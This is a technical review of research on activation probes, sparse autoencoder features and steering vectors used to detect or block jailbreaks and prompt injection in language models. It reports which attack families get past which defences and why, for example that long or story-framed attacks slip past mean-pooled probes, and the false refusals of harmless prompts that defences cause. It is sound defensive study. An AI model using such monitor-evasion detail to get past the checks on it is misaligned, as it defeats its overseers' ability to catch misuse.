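Sparse autoencoders learn their features from unlabelled text, so a feature can't pick up chance patterns in a small labelled dataset as a probe can. This is a reason to expect features to keep their meaning in new settings, but dense probes did better in DeepMind's test on harmful intent.

Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, tested how well SAE features and linear probes detect answerability, meaning whether a model has what it needs to answer a question. They searched about 131,000 SAE features of the Gemma 2 model for the single features that best predicted answerability on 2,000 questions about short passages from the SQuAD dataset. They trained the probes on the same questions. On new SQuAD questions, the best features were about 80% accurate and the probes about 90%.

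On other datasets, neither the probe nor the features were consistently better. At the later of the two layers tested, the probe and several features worked well on equations that might lack a needed variable. A few features matched the probe on another set of reading questions. On questions about the age of a celebrity or an invented person, some features did well and the probe did badly. The features did badly on yes-or-no questions about a passage.

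For example, suppose a feature responds when a question mentions something that the passage does not. In SQuAD, it is active for 80% of unanswerable questions and 20% of answerable ones, so it is 80% accurate on a balanced test. Anyone who inspected it on SQuAD would reasonably name it "unanswerable question". It would also work on the equations, because the unanswerable ones ask about a variable missing from the list.

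On the celebrity questions, however, the text always names the person and never gives an age. The right label depends on whether the model knows the person, so the feature is equally active for both labels and its accuracy falls to 50%. The feature has kept its meaning, but it never represented answerability. SQuAD contained too few kinds of unanswerable question for anyone to notice this.

If all 131,000 features were random, the best would be only about 55% accurate on 2,000 examples, so luck in the search can't explain an accuracy of 80%. The selected features must therefore track a real pattern, though it may be narrower than the whole concept. Heindrich and colleagues suspect feature splitting, in which an SAE represents one broad concept with several narrower features.

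Their other results support this explanation. For each dataset, some feature was more than 80% accurate, but the search on SQuAD often did not find it. A developer without examples from the new domain would have no way to identify it. Combining up to five features improved accuracy on SQuAD, but on the other datasets it did not beat the best single feature.

The choice of training data affected the probes too. Probes trained on ten different random samples of SQuAD had very similar directions, yet their accuracy on the other datasets varied widely. All of the probes and features worked on five rewordings of the SQuAD prompt, so passing a paraphrase test did not predict success on a new kind of question. Training on the yes-or-no dataset instead often gave considerably worse results. That dataset's unanswerable items paired a passage with a question about a similar passage, so they covered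 only one kind of unanswerability.

### Counting active features as a novelty alarm

If detectors are unreliable on unfamiliar inputs, it would help to know when an input is unfamiliar. *At the Edge of Understanding* (ICML 2026) reports that out-of-distribution prompts activate more SAE features than ordinary ones, and that many of the extra concepts are spurious. This happens with both jailbreaks and subtle typos. The paper uses this effect to measure how far a prompt has shifted from normal data, and applies the measure in a fine-tuning method intended to make models more resistant to attack.

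A monitor could raise an alarm whenever the number of active features exceeds a threshold. Its usefulness would depend on how much the counts for harmless and harmful prompts overlap. Suppose that ordinary prompts have 100 active features on average and jailbreaks have 130, with normally distributed counts and a standard deviation of 15 in both groups. The AUROC would be 0.92, but a threshold of about 146 features, which would flag only 0.1% of ordinary prompts, would catch just 14% of jailbreaks. Lowering the threshold to about 125 would catch 64% of jailbreaks but flag 5% of ordinary prompts.

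Typos make this worse, because ordinary users make them often. If typos raised the average to 115 features, the stricter threshold would flag 1.8% of harmless prompts with typos, 18 times the intended rate. Prompts in rare languages or about specialised subjects might have the same problem. This kind of alarm detects unfamiliarity, which is much more common than misuse, so it would be better used to pass prompts to a slower classifier, as in a cascade, than to refuse them automatically.

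The count could also miss new combinations of familiar concepts. A familiar kind of harmful request in a familiar framing may activate the usual features for each and few others. The total would then look normal even if that request and framing had never occurred together. A monitor could track pairs of features instead, but 131,000 features form about 8.6 billion pairs, so many harmless prompts would contain a pair the monitor had never recorded.

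### What activations encode and what models do

Two studies from 2026 found that probe results can differ from the models' own answers, although researchers often treat a successful probe as evidence that a model understands a concept.

Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Evaluating Adjective-Noun Compositionality in LLMs*, studied how 12 open-weight models combine adjectives with nouns. They asked the models whether a phrase implies its noun (a new record is a record, but an alleged thief may not be a thief) and whether the adjective still applies when the noun is replaced by a broader one (a red car is a red vehicle, but a small elephant is not a small animal). They also trained linear probes to predict the right answer from the models' activations. The probes did better than chance across models and layers, while the models' own scores varied widely. On the first kind of question, the instruction-tuned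 version of LLaMA 2 7B scored 18, while the version without that tuning scored 78.

Some of this gap probably comes from models giving the same answer to every question. Five of the 12 models seem to have done this on the second kind of question, where they scored exactly 33.33%. The scores are weighted F1, which averages the F1 score for each label according to how common the label is. On a test with equal numbers of both labels, a model that always gives the same answer gets 2/3 for one label and 0 for the other, which averages 33.33%. These five scores are therefore weak evidence of what the models had computed.

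The probe results are also inconclusive. A classifier could learn that "alleged" usually blocks an inference and "new" usually allows it, without combining the adjective with the noun. Dhar and colleagues note that their probes show only that the information is present, not that the model uses it.

Radouane, Moreno and Tamine (2026) included a proper compositional split in *Geo-Spatial Concept Probing of Large Language Models*. They asked eight models about places in Britain, with questions such as whether one district is west of another and far from it. They trained probes to identify each question's type from the average activation over the question. The types were direction, distance, topology (whether one place lies within or borders another), and combinations of these. Questions that combined distance and direction used only north and south in the training set, and only east and west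 in the test set.

| Model | Probe accuracy on withheld combinations | Yes-or-no accuracy | Yes-or-no consistency | Multiple-choice consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99.9 | 55.0 | 25.7 | 48.7 |
| Qwen3 8B | 99.6 | 48.0 | 10.8 | 24.3 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 99.1 | 49.1 | 0.3 | 28.5 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 49.2 | 51.7 | 18.1 | 31.6 |

Consistency is how often the model correctly answers both a question and its opposite, such as "Is A east of B?" and "Is A west of B?" Random yes-or-no answers would be 50% accurate and 25% consistent. Qwen3 1.7B was about 49% accurate but almost never consistent, so it must have given the same answer to both questions in nearly every pair.

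The probes for Llama and Qwen generalised almost perfectly to the withheld combinations, but their task was easy. They detected a question's topic, which is largely clear from its wording, rather than whether the answer was yes. Their success therefore doesn't show that the models had the right answers in their activations and failed to use them. Similarly, a misuse probe might detect every request for access to an account but not whether the user owns the account.

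The results for Mistral are harder to explain. Its probes were only about 53% accurate even on an ordinary random split, yet the model answered multiple-choice questions more consistently than any of the Qwen models. Radouane and colleagues attribute the poor probes to a limited capacity for abstraction in the Mistral models. Alternatively, the shared training procedure for the probes may not have suited the scale of Mistral's activations. Probe accuracy was a poor predictor of which models would answer consistently.

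### What a successful probe proves

If a linear probe works on new examples, the activations contain the information in a form that a linear classifier can read, at least for inputs like those in the test. This does not prove that the model learned to represent the concept. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, draw on a known mathematical result that a linear probe can read almost any smooth property of the input from a random network if the network is wide enough. Such a network computes so many different functions of its input that some weighted sum of them approximates the property.

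To tell a learned representation from this kind of accident, they also run the prediction in reverse. An ordinary probe predicts concepts from activations. Reverse predictivity measures how well the concepts predict the activations:

R²_rev = 1 − (squared error when predicting activations from concepts) / (total variation of the activations)

Suppose an activation consists of 100 independent numbers with equal variance, and two of them encode the concepts. A probe can recover the concepts perfectly, but R²_rev is only 0.02 because the other 98 numbers are unrelated to the concepts. If the whole activation were a linear function of the concepts, R²_rev would be 1.

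In a simulation with 1,024-dimensional activations, probes read two hidden properties perfectly from both a trained network and a random one. With a penalty on large weights, the trained network's R²_rev was 0.996 and the random network's was about 0.2. The researchers then tested DINOv3, an image model, on drawings of people and animals. Probes for the figures' positions had an R² of 0.91 on the trained model and 0.66 on a randomly initialised copy, while R²_rev was 0.19 and 0.02 respectively. Training had therefore added structure aligned with the positions, but most of the model's activity was unrelated to them.

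A low R²_rev would not be surprising for a single safety concept in a language model, because the model has to represent much more than harm. Even the two truth directions that Bürger and colleagues found explain only about 10% of the variation in the raw activations. Kutluozen and colleagues, who did not test language models, acknowledge that their measure undervalues concepts that are rare or occupy directions with little variance, and suggest that transfer tests detect these concepts better.

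They also tested unseen combinations directly, using three standard sets of computer-generated images. They trained the probes on half of the combinations of two properties, such as position or colour, and tested them on the other half. The table gives the results for DINOv3 and for randomly initialised copies of it.

| Images | Weights | Probe R², ordinary test | Probe R², unseen combinations | R²_rev |
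|---|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | Trained | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.09 |
| | Random | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.61 |
| 3D Shapes | Trained | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.11 |
| | Random | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.67 |
| MPI3D | Trained | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.19 |
| | Random | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.40 |

The probes did as well on withheld combinations as on ordinary test images, regardless of R²_rev. On 3D Shapes, the random network did as well as the trained one. These images show one object against a plain background, so properties such as position and colour stay readable even in a network that barely transforms its input. A probe can therefore succeed on withheld combinations because the dataset is easy, rather than because of anything the model learned. A developer can check for this by training the same probe on an untrained copy of the language model and on simple word counts. If either baseline does as well on the withheld combinations,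 the test provides no evidence that the model's learned representation made the probe generalise.

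## Does steering work on unseen attacks and combinations?

To stop an unfamiliar jailbreak, a steering defence has to push the model's activations in a direction that still leads to refusal. It also has to distinguish attacks from harmless prompts, so that it leaves the harmless ones alone. Experiments since 2024 suggest that finding a direction that works on new attacks is much easier than detecting when to use it.

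### One jailbreak's vector against the others

In an early study, *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, Ball, Kreuter and Rimsky (2024) found that a steering vector taken from one kind of jailbreak can reduce the success of other kinds. They suggested that different jailbreaks may work through similar internal mechanisms. Their 2026 version, published as Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery, covers 26 kinds of jailbreak and seven chat models that are now old.

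For each kind of jailbreak that worked, they took 282 harmful requests and computed

j = mean of (activation with the jailbreak − activation without it)

at the last token of the instruction, in a middle layer. While the model ran, they subtracted j from the activation at every token. They tested each vector on 20 successful jailbreaks of every kind, so the success rate without steering was 100%.

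On the four models easiest to jailbreak, steering with a jailbreak vector cut the average success rate to between 0% and 14%, depending on the vector. A random vector of the same length also stopped many attacks, but it left the rate between 57% and 71%. The vector from GCG, which adds unreadable strings to prompts, stopped every jailbreak in the test on all three models where the team could compute it. The averages include the kind of jailbreak each vector came from, but that is only about one kind in thirteen.

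A steering vector made from one attack can work on a different attack if both lower the model's harmfulness score. Suppose that each activation has three numbers, which track harmfulness, role play and a strange string of characters. A plain harmful request has the activation (2, 0, 0). Role play changes it by (−2, 2, 0), and the strange string changes it by (−2, 0, 2). These two vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.5, which is within the range of averages that Ball and colleagues measured (0.49 to 0.66). The harmful request with the strange string has the activation (0, 0, 2). Subtracting the role-play vector gives (2, −2, 2), which restores the harmfulness score to 2 even though the request contained no role play.

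The same subtraction changes a harmless prompt's activation from (0, 0, 0) to (2, −2, 0), which makes the prompt look as harmful as the plain harmful request. Steering with a fixed vector generalises to new attacks because it doesn't depend on detecting them, but for the same reason it also changes every harmless prompt.

The researchers tested how much of the effect came from harmfulness by removing that component from each vector. On Vicuna 13B, the average attack success rate after steering rose from 2% to 48%, so most of the protection came from restoring something close to the refusal feature. On MPT 7B, it rose only from 5% to 7%, so that model's vectors must have shared something else.

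Steering also made the models less capable. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell by up to 2.8 points on the Vicuna and MPT models, up to 5 on the Llama models and 16 on Qwen 14B, the model on which steering stopped almost every jailbreak. MMLU does not test whether a model refuses harmless requests that sound dangerous, so a model could keep its score while refusing many of them.

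### When steering has to recognise the attack

Later methods try to spare harmless prompts by making the push depend on the activation. AlphaSteer, from 2025, does this with a matrix Φ:

h ← h + Φh

Developers fit Φ so that Φh points towards refusal for harmful prompts and is close to zero for harmless ones. The matrix therefore acts partly as a detector and, like a probe, can fail on unfamiliar inputs.

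In *Steering Beyond the Support*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this by fitting AlphaSteer to one, two, three and then all six attack families. The families that earlier sections did not cover are GPTFuzz, which modifies human-written templates; TAP, which builds on PAIR; and FewShot, an older automated method. The table gives the average harmfulness of Mistral 7B's answers on a scale from 0 to 100. The last row shows the team's own method, which uses no jailbreaks in training.

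| Attack families in training | GCG | AutoDAN | GPTFuzz | PAIR | TAP | FewShot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 63.3 | 74.7 | 51.3 | 62.9 | 65.5 | 40.6 |
| AlphaSteer: GCG | 8.8 | 35.8 | 27.1 | 38.5 | 41.3 | 18.8 |
| AlphaSteer: GCG, AutoDAN | 8.1 | 1.9 | 24.4 | 37.5 | 38.4 | 16.7 |
| AlphaSteer: GCG, AutoDAN, GPTFuzz | 8.4 | 1.5 | 4.2 | 35.7 | 36.7 | 16.4 |
| AlphaSteer: all six | 8.2 | 1.8 | 3.4 | 7.8 | 7.2 | 6.8 |
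| Chen and colleagues' method: none | 7.1 | 1.4 | 3.2 | 6.3 | 6.7 | 6.9 |

Adding a family to the training set lowered the score on that family but did little for the families still unseen. The average score on unseen families was 32.3 after training on one family, 29.2 after two and 29.6 after three. Once training included all six, every score was between 1.8 and 8.2.

Those three averages cover different sets of attacks, because a family leaves the unseen group when it enters training. PAIR, TAP and FewShot stayed unseen throughout. Their average was 56.3 without a defence, 32.8 after training on GCG alone, 30.8 with a second family added and 29.6 with a third. Training on GCG alone therefore removed about 40% of the harm from these three attacks, and adding the other two families removed only a little more.

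Training on one attack didn't help much against a similar one either. Chen and colleagues class both AutoDAN and GPTFuzz as long-template attacks, yet adding AutoDAN to training lowered the GPTFuzz score only from 27.1 to 24.4. PAIR and TAP are also closely related, but the team added them in the same step, so the experiment can't show whether training on one would have covered the other.

AlphaSteer's poor transfer is compatible with the earlier success of fixed vectors. Ball and colleagues applied their vectors to every prompt, whereas AlphaSteer has to steer strongly on attacks and hardly at all on harmless prompts, and it learns that distinction from its training data. Chen and colleagues also tested ROSI, which writes one fixed safety vector into the model's weights. On Mistral, ROSI lowered the average score across the six families to 8.5, but the model then refused 36% of harmless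 prompts that resemble harmful ones, up from 2%.

### Training on simulated jailbreaks

Chen and colleagues train on simulated jailbreaks instead of collecting more real ones. ReFAT, a defence that suppresses a model's refusal feature during training, applies the same idea with a single direction. Chen and colleagues use 512 directions and keep changing them during training to find the ones their defence handles worst.

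They start with a search for directions that change the model's behaviour, using no labelled attacks. The search adds a candidate direction v at an early layer and measures how much the activation at a later layer changes:

Δh(v) = (later activation with v added) − (later activation without v)

A useful direction causes a large change that is similar for many prompts. For each v, the search therefore also learns a direction u in the later layer and maximises

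D = average of u·Δh(v) − λ(‖UᵀU − I‖² + ‖VᵀV − I‖²)

V and U contain the directions v and u as columns, and I is the identity matrix. The term in brackets is zero when the directions in each set have length 1 and are orthogonal, so it stops the search from finding the same direction 512 times. Nothing in D refers to safety. Some of the directions change the language or style of the answer, but for a typical harmful request, between 148 and 267 of the 512 led the model to comply, depending on the model.

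The team then simulates a jailbreak by adding one of these directions to the activation h_r of a harmful request that the model refuses:

h_sim = h_r + R·v

The strength R has to be large enough to change the model's behaviour without producing nonsense.

The defence itself is a small neural network f, called a potential, which gives every activation a single number. Training makes this number high for activations that lead to refusal. The gradient ∇f(h) points in the direction in which f increases fastest, and while the model runs, the defence takes 20 small steps uphill:

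h ← h + η∇f(h)

Suppose each activation is a single number, and f is flat below 1, rises with a slope of 1 between 1 and 4, and is flat again above 4, where the model refuses. With η = 0.1, twenty steps move a jailbreak from 2 to 4. A harmless prompt at 0.5 does not move, because f is flat there.

Training alternates between an outer step, which improves the potential, and an inner step, which looks for simulated jailbreaks that the potential fails to move. The outer step minimises

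L_g + λ₁L_b + λ₂L_j

L_g is the average of f over harmless and simulated jailbroken activations minus its average over refusals, plus a penalty for slopes steeper than 1. Minimising it makes f highest at refusals. L_b is the average squared slope at harmless activations, so minimising it flattens f there. L_j is the negative of the average squared slope at simulated jailbreaks, so minimising it makes f steep there. The team sets λ₁ to 100 and λ₂ to 1, which gives far more weight to leaving harmless prompts alone.

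The inner step keeps f fixed and changes the directions V to maximise

L_j + γD

L_j is highest where f is nearly flat, so maximising it finds simulated jailbreaks that the defence would barely move. D keeps the directions varied and effective. The next outer step makes f steeper around the new examples, and the cycle repeats.

The training data were 1,000 plain harmful requests, 500 ordinary harmless prompts and 500 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. The next table compares the resulting defence with others on three models. For each model, it gives the average harmfulness score over the six attack families and the percentage of borderline harmless prompts refused. Circuit Breakers is a fine-tuning method that disrupts the model's activations on harmful content. AlphaSteer's training data included all six attack families.

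| Defence | Llama 3 8B: harm | Llama 3 8B: refused | Mistral 7B: harm | Mistral 7B: refused | Qwen2.5 7B: harm | Qwen2.5 7B: refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.9 | 7.4 | 59.7 | 1.7 | 33.3 | 4.6 |
| Circuit Breakers | 3.9 | 49.0 | 5.4 | 83.3 | 5.7 | 35.5 |
| AlphaSteer | 5.4 | 24.4 | 5.9 | 25.6 | 4.5 | 25.5 |
| Simulated jailbreaks | 4.0 | 16.6 | 5.3 | 20.7 | 4.5 | 23.3 |

The new method, given no real jailbreaks, did about as well as AlphaSteer did when given examples of every attack in the test. Chen and colleagues describe the new method's results as attack success rates mostly below 5%, but the numbers are average harmfulness scores. Ten of the 18 scores are below 5 and all are below 7.2. An average of 5 could mean that one attack in twenty got a fully harmful answer, or that many attacks got slightly useful ones.

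The main drawback is that Mistral refused about twelve times as many borderline harmless prompts with the defence as without it. These prompts came from OR-Bench, which also supplied harmless training examples, so the false refusal rate could be higher on unfamiliar borderline prompts. Scores on three tests of reasoning, truthfulness and mathematics fell by at most 4 points. Taking more than 20 steps uphill lowers harmfulness further but increases false refusals.

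The simulated examples seem to matter more than the neural network. Replacing the network with a linear map and a single step raised Mistral's score on PAIR only from 6.3 to 7.8. If both versions were trained on the same simulated jailbreaks, a method as simple as AlphaSteer can cope with unseen attacks once its training data cover enough of the activation space.

Chen and colleagues also measured how closely the simulations resembled real attacks. For each attack family, they found the ten directions in which real jailbreak activations varied most, then calculated what share of a simulated activation's squared length lay along those directions. On Llama, this share grew during training while answers became less harmful. Without the search for difficult examples, the share stayed low and the defence improved less. The measure uses only the 20 best-matching simulations for each family, and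 the researchers don't claim it proves that closer resemblance improved the defence.

All six attack families are well known, and their methods date from 2022 and 2023. The training data contained no jailbreaks, but the team chose the number of steps after comparing settings on HarmBench, the benchmark also used in the main test. A fairer test would fix every setting first and then use attacks that appeared later. The researchers expect difficulty with requests in ciphers or other encodings, because adding a direction to a plain request may never produce activations like those of an encoded request. Attackers who could optimise against the defended Mistral roughly doubled its harmfulness score, but it remained far below the score without a defence.

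### Making activations consistent

Activation consistency training uses the model's own response to a plain request as the target. A model that refuses a plain harmful request should also refuse a jailbreak version of it if the model's activations just before the answer are the same for both. In *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*, Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026) fine-tuned five open-weight reasoning models on plain harmful requests, each paired with a jailbreak version that had worked.

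The two prompts in a pair may have no words in common, but they end with the same few tokens, which mark the end of the user's turn and the start of the assistant's. There are typically about six of these. At every layer ℓ and each shared token t, the training minimises the squared distance

‖h_new(jailbreak version)[ℓ, t] − h_old(plain request)[ℓ, t]‖²

summed over layers and tokens. Here h_new comes from the model in training and h_old from a frozen copy of the original. The same loss on harmless prompts, with the identical prompt on both sides, discourages other changes. The method needs no sample answers, which is convenient for reasoning models because their answers can run to thousands of tokens.

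Each model had about 100 training pairs, all with PAIR-style jailbreaks. The comparison method, output consistency training, used the same pairs but trained the model to write the answer it would have given to the plain request. The table shows the percentage of jailbreaks that succeeded and the change in MMLU accuracy, in percentage points.

| Model | Success, original | Success, activation training | Success, output training | MMLU, activation training | MMLU, output training |
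|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 62.6 | 0.0 | 18.4 | −5.3 | −1.0 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 63.2 | 2.4 | 51.0 | −3.5 | −2.1 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 73.5 | 11.2 | 14.3 | −2.7 | −0.4 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 30.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 | −5.8 | −2.4 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 12.2 | 4.5 | 0.0 | −7.9 | −2.4 |

On Qwen3 8B, attack success fell from 62.6% to 0.0% (the 95% confidence interval extends to 3.8%). The researchers withheld harmful requests for this test but not attack templates, so the result shows that the defence carries over to new harmful requests under a familiar style of attack. It is not comparable with AlphaSteer's results on unseen attack families.

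The same paper has a better test of new attacks in its experiments on prompt injection, where someone hides instructions in data that the model is processing. Training used two simple forms of hidden instruction. SEP, a benchmark not used in training, varies where the instruction appears. On SEP, attack success fell from 73.9% to 2.7% for Qwen3 8B, but only from 96.5% to 31.7% for Phi-4-reasoning and from 73.2% to 21.7% for GPT-OSS.

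Shah and colleagues then trained a separate attacking model against each defended model. In the jailbreak tests, these adaptive attackers had almost no success against three of the five models but did better against Gemma and the smallest Qwen. Activation training usually held up better than output training. However, the attackers started from examples in the same PAIR style the defence was trained on, so they may not have tried very different tactics. In the prompt injection tests, the attackers often succeeded against all five models.

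In another test, the team replaced a model's reasoning about a jailbreak with reasoning from an undefended model that had decided to comply. Models with activation training still refused at least 98% of the time, while most of those with output training often complied. Training hadn't included this manipulation, so the result is some evidence that the defence works beyond its training examples. It probably works here because it acts on the tokens just before the reasoning starts.

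Part of the change from training is a fixed shift in the model's activations. Averaging the difference between the trained and original models' activations on jailbreaks gave one steering direction per layer. Adding these directions to the original Qwen3 8B at moderate strength made it refuse some of the jailbreaks and almost no harmless prompts. At the strongest setting, it refused nearly all the jailbreaks but also about 21% of harmless prompts. The effect was clear on both Qwen models but only partial on the other three. A fixed direction can reproduce much of the defence on some models, but it again applies to harmful and harmless prompts alike.

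### Several vectors at once

A developer may want to steer a model toward more than one behaviour at once, such as refusing weapons questions and answering in Polish. The easiest way is to add the steering vectors for each behaviour. But a vector that works alone may fail when another vector has already changed the activations.

In *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026), adding a second vector reduced the expression of the intended traits by at least 15% with every method tested. One trait often dominated the other, and many answers were somewhat incoherent. Placing the vectors at different layers seemed to strengthen the effects of both but reduce coherence.

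In *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering*, Kang, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) had more success with different layers. They computed separate vectors for output language, brevity and refusal, tuned each one alone and then combined them on four models, one with 8 billion parameters and the others with 14 to 70 billion. The language and refusal vectors were almost orthogonal, and together they worked better than written instructions. The language and brevity vectors overlapped slightly in later layers, and combining them was less reliable and generally worked worse than instructions. The researchers suggest that orthogonal vectors combine well because they interfere less, but three attributes are too few to establish a rule.

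The most extensive test comes from Gurgurov, Maurya and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Activation Steering Across Languages and Behaviors with Contextual Gates*. They combined nine languages with 14 directions of behaviour, such as formal or informal and truthful or untruthful, on nine models. Instead of a fixed strength, their method gives each vector d a gate:

α = w·h + b, then h ← h + αd

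The gate has the same form as a linear probe, but its output sets the steering strength. The table gives average scores for the 126 language-behaviour pairs. Each score is a harmonic mean of success on both attributes and, where needed, the answer's relevance.

| Method | What the developers tuned or trained on | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed strengths | Each attribute alone | 49.6 |
| Separate gates | Each attribute alone | 64.8 |
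| Second gate trained with the first one active | The combination | 78.3 |
| Gates trained together | The combination | 82.5 |
| Written instructions | Nothing | 72.4 |

The separate gates are a test of unseen combinations because they were trained on each attribute but never on two at once. They scored 17.7 points lower than gates trained on the combination, and also lower than simply asking the model. During training, each gate read activations that no other vector had changed. In the combination, the other vector has already altered those activations at earlier layers, so steering itself creates a kind of distribution shift.

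Fixed vectors also made the models less accurate on knowledge and reasoning tests. Across two Llama models and four tests, average accuracy was 70.7% without steering, 62.3% with one fixed vector and 41.6% with two. If the losses had simply added up, accuracy with two vectors would have been about 54%. Gates trained together kept accuracy at 63.9% and also worked in six languages absent from training. However, each combination of behaviours still needed its own training, so the language result is not evidence that the gates generalise to new combinations.

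None of these three studies reports testing combined vectors as a defence against unseen jailbreaks or unseen combinations of jailbreak tactics. Gurgurov and colleagues' experiments cover safety-related attributes, including refusal, toxicity and bias, but they measure control over known attributes with standard prompts. Kang and colleagues' refusal vector makes models refuse less.

Success with languages may also be a poor guide to how well combined defences work. Language and refusal vectors are nearly orthogonal, whereas the jailbreak vectors of Ball and colleagues had average similarities of about 0.5 or more. In the example with role play and a strange string, subtracting both vectors from a harmless prompt gives (4, −2, −2), which is twice as far along the harmfulness direction as a plain harmful request. A defence that subtracts a vector for every known tactic could therefore cause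 more false refusals with each tactic added. A test would need prompts that combine two tactics, vectors fitted to each tactic alone, and harmless requests that use the same combinations of tactics.

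## Why do studies of the same methods disagree?

Smith and colleagues' linear probe ranked harmful prompts almost perfectly on a test that included withheld jailbreaks, and only about 1.4% of red-teamers' attacks got past Anthropic's probe. But some of Wang and colleagues' probes caught none of the prompts in an unseen harmful collection, and Doda's last-token probes missed up to 36% of jailbroken requests. In all four studies, researchers trained small classifiers on a language model's activations. The studies differed in how the classifier read the activations, what it learned from, where the researchers set the threshold, and what they withheld from training.

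### Pooling in the Gemini probes

Kramár and colleagues' study shows most clearly how much the readout matters, because they compared many readouts on the same model and test prompts. They trained each type of probe on activations from a middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash, starting from 100 random points, and kept the version with the lowest validation error. The training set had 3,175 examples, of which the paper lists only 41 as multi-turn attacks. The team chose thresholds using only short attacks and short ordinary prompts. None of these ordinary prompts concerned coding, whereas all the short ordinary prompts in the test did.

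A probe scores each token, and pooling combines these into one score for the whole prompt. Suppose harmless tokens score −1, tokens in a harmful passage score 4, and the probe flags any prompt with a pooled score above zero. With mean pooling, a prompt with ten harmless tokens and ten harmful ones scores (−10 + 40)/20 = 1.5, so the probe flags it. If the same ten harmful tokens appear in a prompt of 1,000 tokens, the mean is (−990 + 40)/1,000 = −0.95, and the probe misses the attack even though it scored every token correctly.

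Attention pooling uses a weighted average instead:

f = [e^(q·y₁)(v·y₁) + … + e^(q·yₙ)(v·yₙ)] / [e^(q·y₁) + … + e^(q·yₙ)]

Here yⱼ is the activation of token j after a small neural network transforms it. The learned vector v gives the token's score, and the learned vector q determines its weight. Each pair of v and q is called a head, and the probe sums the results of several heads. If q·y is 3 for harmful tokens and 0 for harmless ones, each harmful token counts about 20 times as much as a harmless one. That helps in the example, but the 990 harmless tokens still outweigh the ten harmful ones.

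The team's MultiMax design takes the highest-scoring token for each head and adds up the results:

f = sum over heads h of [max over tokens j of v_h·yⱼ]

Extra harmless text can't dilute this score, but a single odd token can cause a false alarm. The team chose a compromise, the rolling-window probe, for its further experiments. This probe computes an attention-weighted average within every window of ten consecutive tokens, then takes the highest average.

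An older design keeps a moving average of the linear scores s,

mⱼ = 0.5·sⱼ + 0.5·mⱼ₋₁

and takes its highest value. The table applies all five methods to the imaginary attacks, and to a harmless prompt of 1,000 tokens in which one odd token scores 4. For simplicity, it uses one head and a plain average within each window.

| Pooling | Attack, 20 tokens | Attack, 1,000 tokens | Harmless, one odd token |
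|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.5 | −0.95 | −1.0 |
| Attention | 3.8 | −0.2 | −0.9 |
| Highest token | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Highest moving average | 4.0 | 4.0 | 1.5 |
| Highest window average | 4.0 | 4.0 | −0.5 |

The next table gives the study's results as percentages of attacks missed and of harmless prompts flagged. Gemini 2.5 Flash, in the last column, read the text of each prompt and followed a written instruction to classify it.

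| Test prompts | Kind in probes' training data | Linear, mean | Linear, moving average | Attention | MultiMax | Rolling window (selected) | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short attacks, missed | Yes | 13.7 | 11.4 | 10.0 | 15.3 | 8.6 | 8.6 |
| Multi-turn attacks, missed | Yes | 63.3 | 5.4 | 35.9 | 30.5 | 26.3 | 13.5 |
| Very long attacks, missed | No | 99.1 | 1.7 | 87.9 | 0.4 | 3.0 | 6.1 |
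| Existing jailbreaks, missed | No | 70.5 | 3.0 | 2.4 | 5.2 | 2.4 | 8.7 |
| Automated red teaming, missed | No | 47.6 | 14.2 | 43.4 | 44.8 | 42.5 | 20.7 |
| Ordinary coding prompts, flagged | Yes | 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Harmless security questions, flagged | Yes | 11.4 | 16.8 | 10.1 | 4.7 | 6.7 | 14.1 |
| Harmless multi-turn security conversations, flagged | Yes | 8.2 | 75.4 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 11.5 | 19.7 |
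| Very long ordinary prompts, flagged | No | 0.5 | 13.6 | 0.0 | 7.8 | 1.2 | 0.7 |

Two studies could disagree about whether probes generalise to new jailbreaks because they tested different probes. The mean-pooled linear probe missed 70.5% of jailbreaks absent from its training data, while the selected probe missed 2.4%. On very long attacks, the linear probe missed 99.1% and the selected probe missed 3.0%. Attention pooling handled the jailbreaks as well as the selected probe did, but missed 87.9% of the very long attacks.

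Better training data can make up for weaker pooling. When the team added very long prompts to an attention probe's training data, the probe missed only 1.3% of very long attacks, though training cost 22 times as much. It still missed 29.3% of multi-turn attacks and 35.5% of the red-teaming prompts, and the selected probe missed 26.3% and 42.5%. The probes may have missed multi-turn attacks because the training data had only 41 examples of them. The red-teaming prompts work each request into a story, so they may contain no short, openly harmful passage that better pooling could detect.

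The study may also underestimate linear probes. On a set of public classification tasks with another model, the team's linear probe had a median AUROC of 0.81, compared with 0.94 for ordinary logistic regression in earlier work. The researchers think this is because they had tuned their training procedure for much larger probes. Anthropic's probe, also linear, did well with smoothing, weighting and activations from every layer.

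### Other choices that change the result

Moving a probe by a few tokens can improve detection of one attack and worsen detection of another. Fomin compared probes that read the last token of the user's message with probes that read the last token before the model's answer. Reading the later token raised detection on the withheld HarmBench dataset from 43% to 65%, but lowered it on a withheld dataset of malicious emails from 71% to 29%. Accuracy also depended on the layer. It was 63% at layer 31 and 7% at layer 19 on a dataset in which 95% of the prompts were malicious. According to *Latent Undertow* (2026), even a typo strongly shifts activations at the altered token, but the effect fades quickly over the following tokens. A probe that reads a single token may therefore be sensitive to a typo in the last word but not to the same typo earlier in the prompt.

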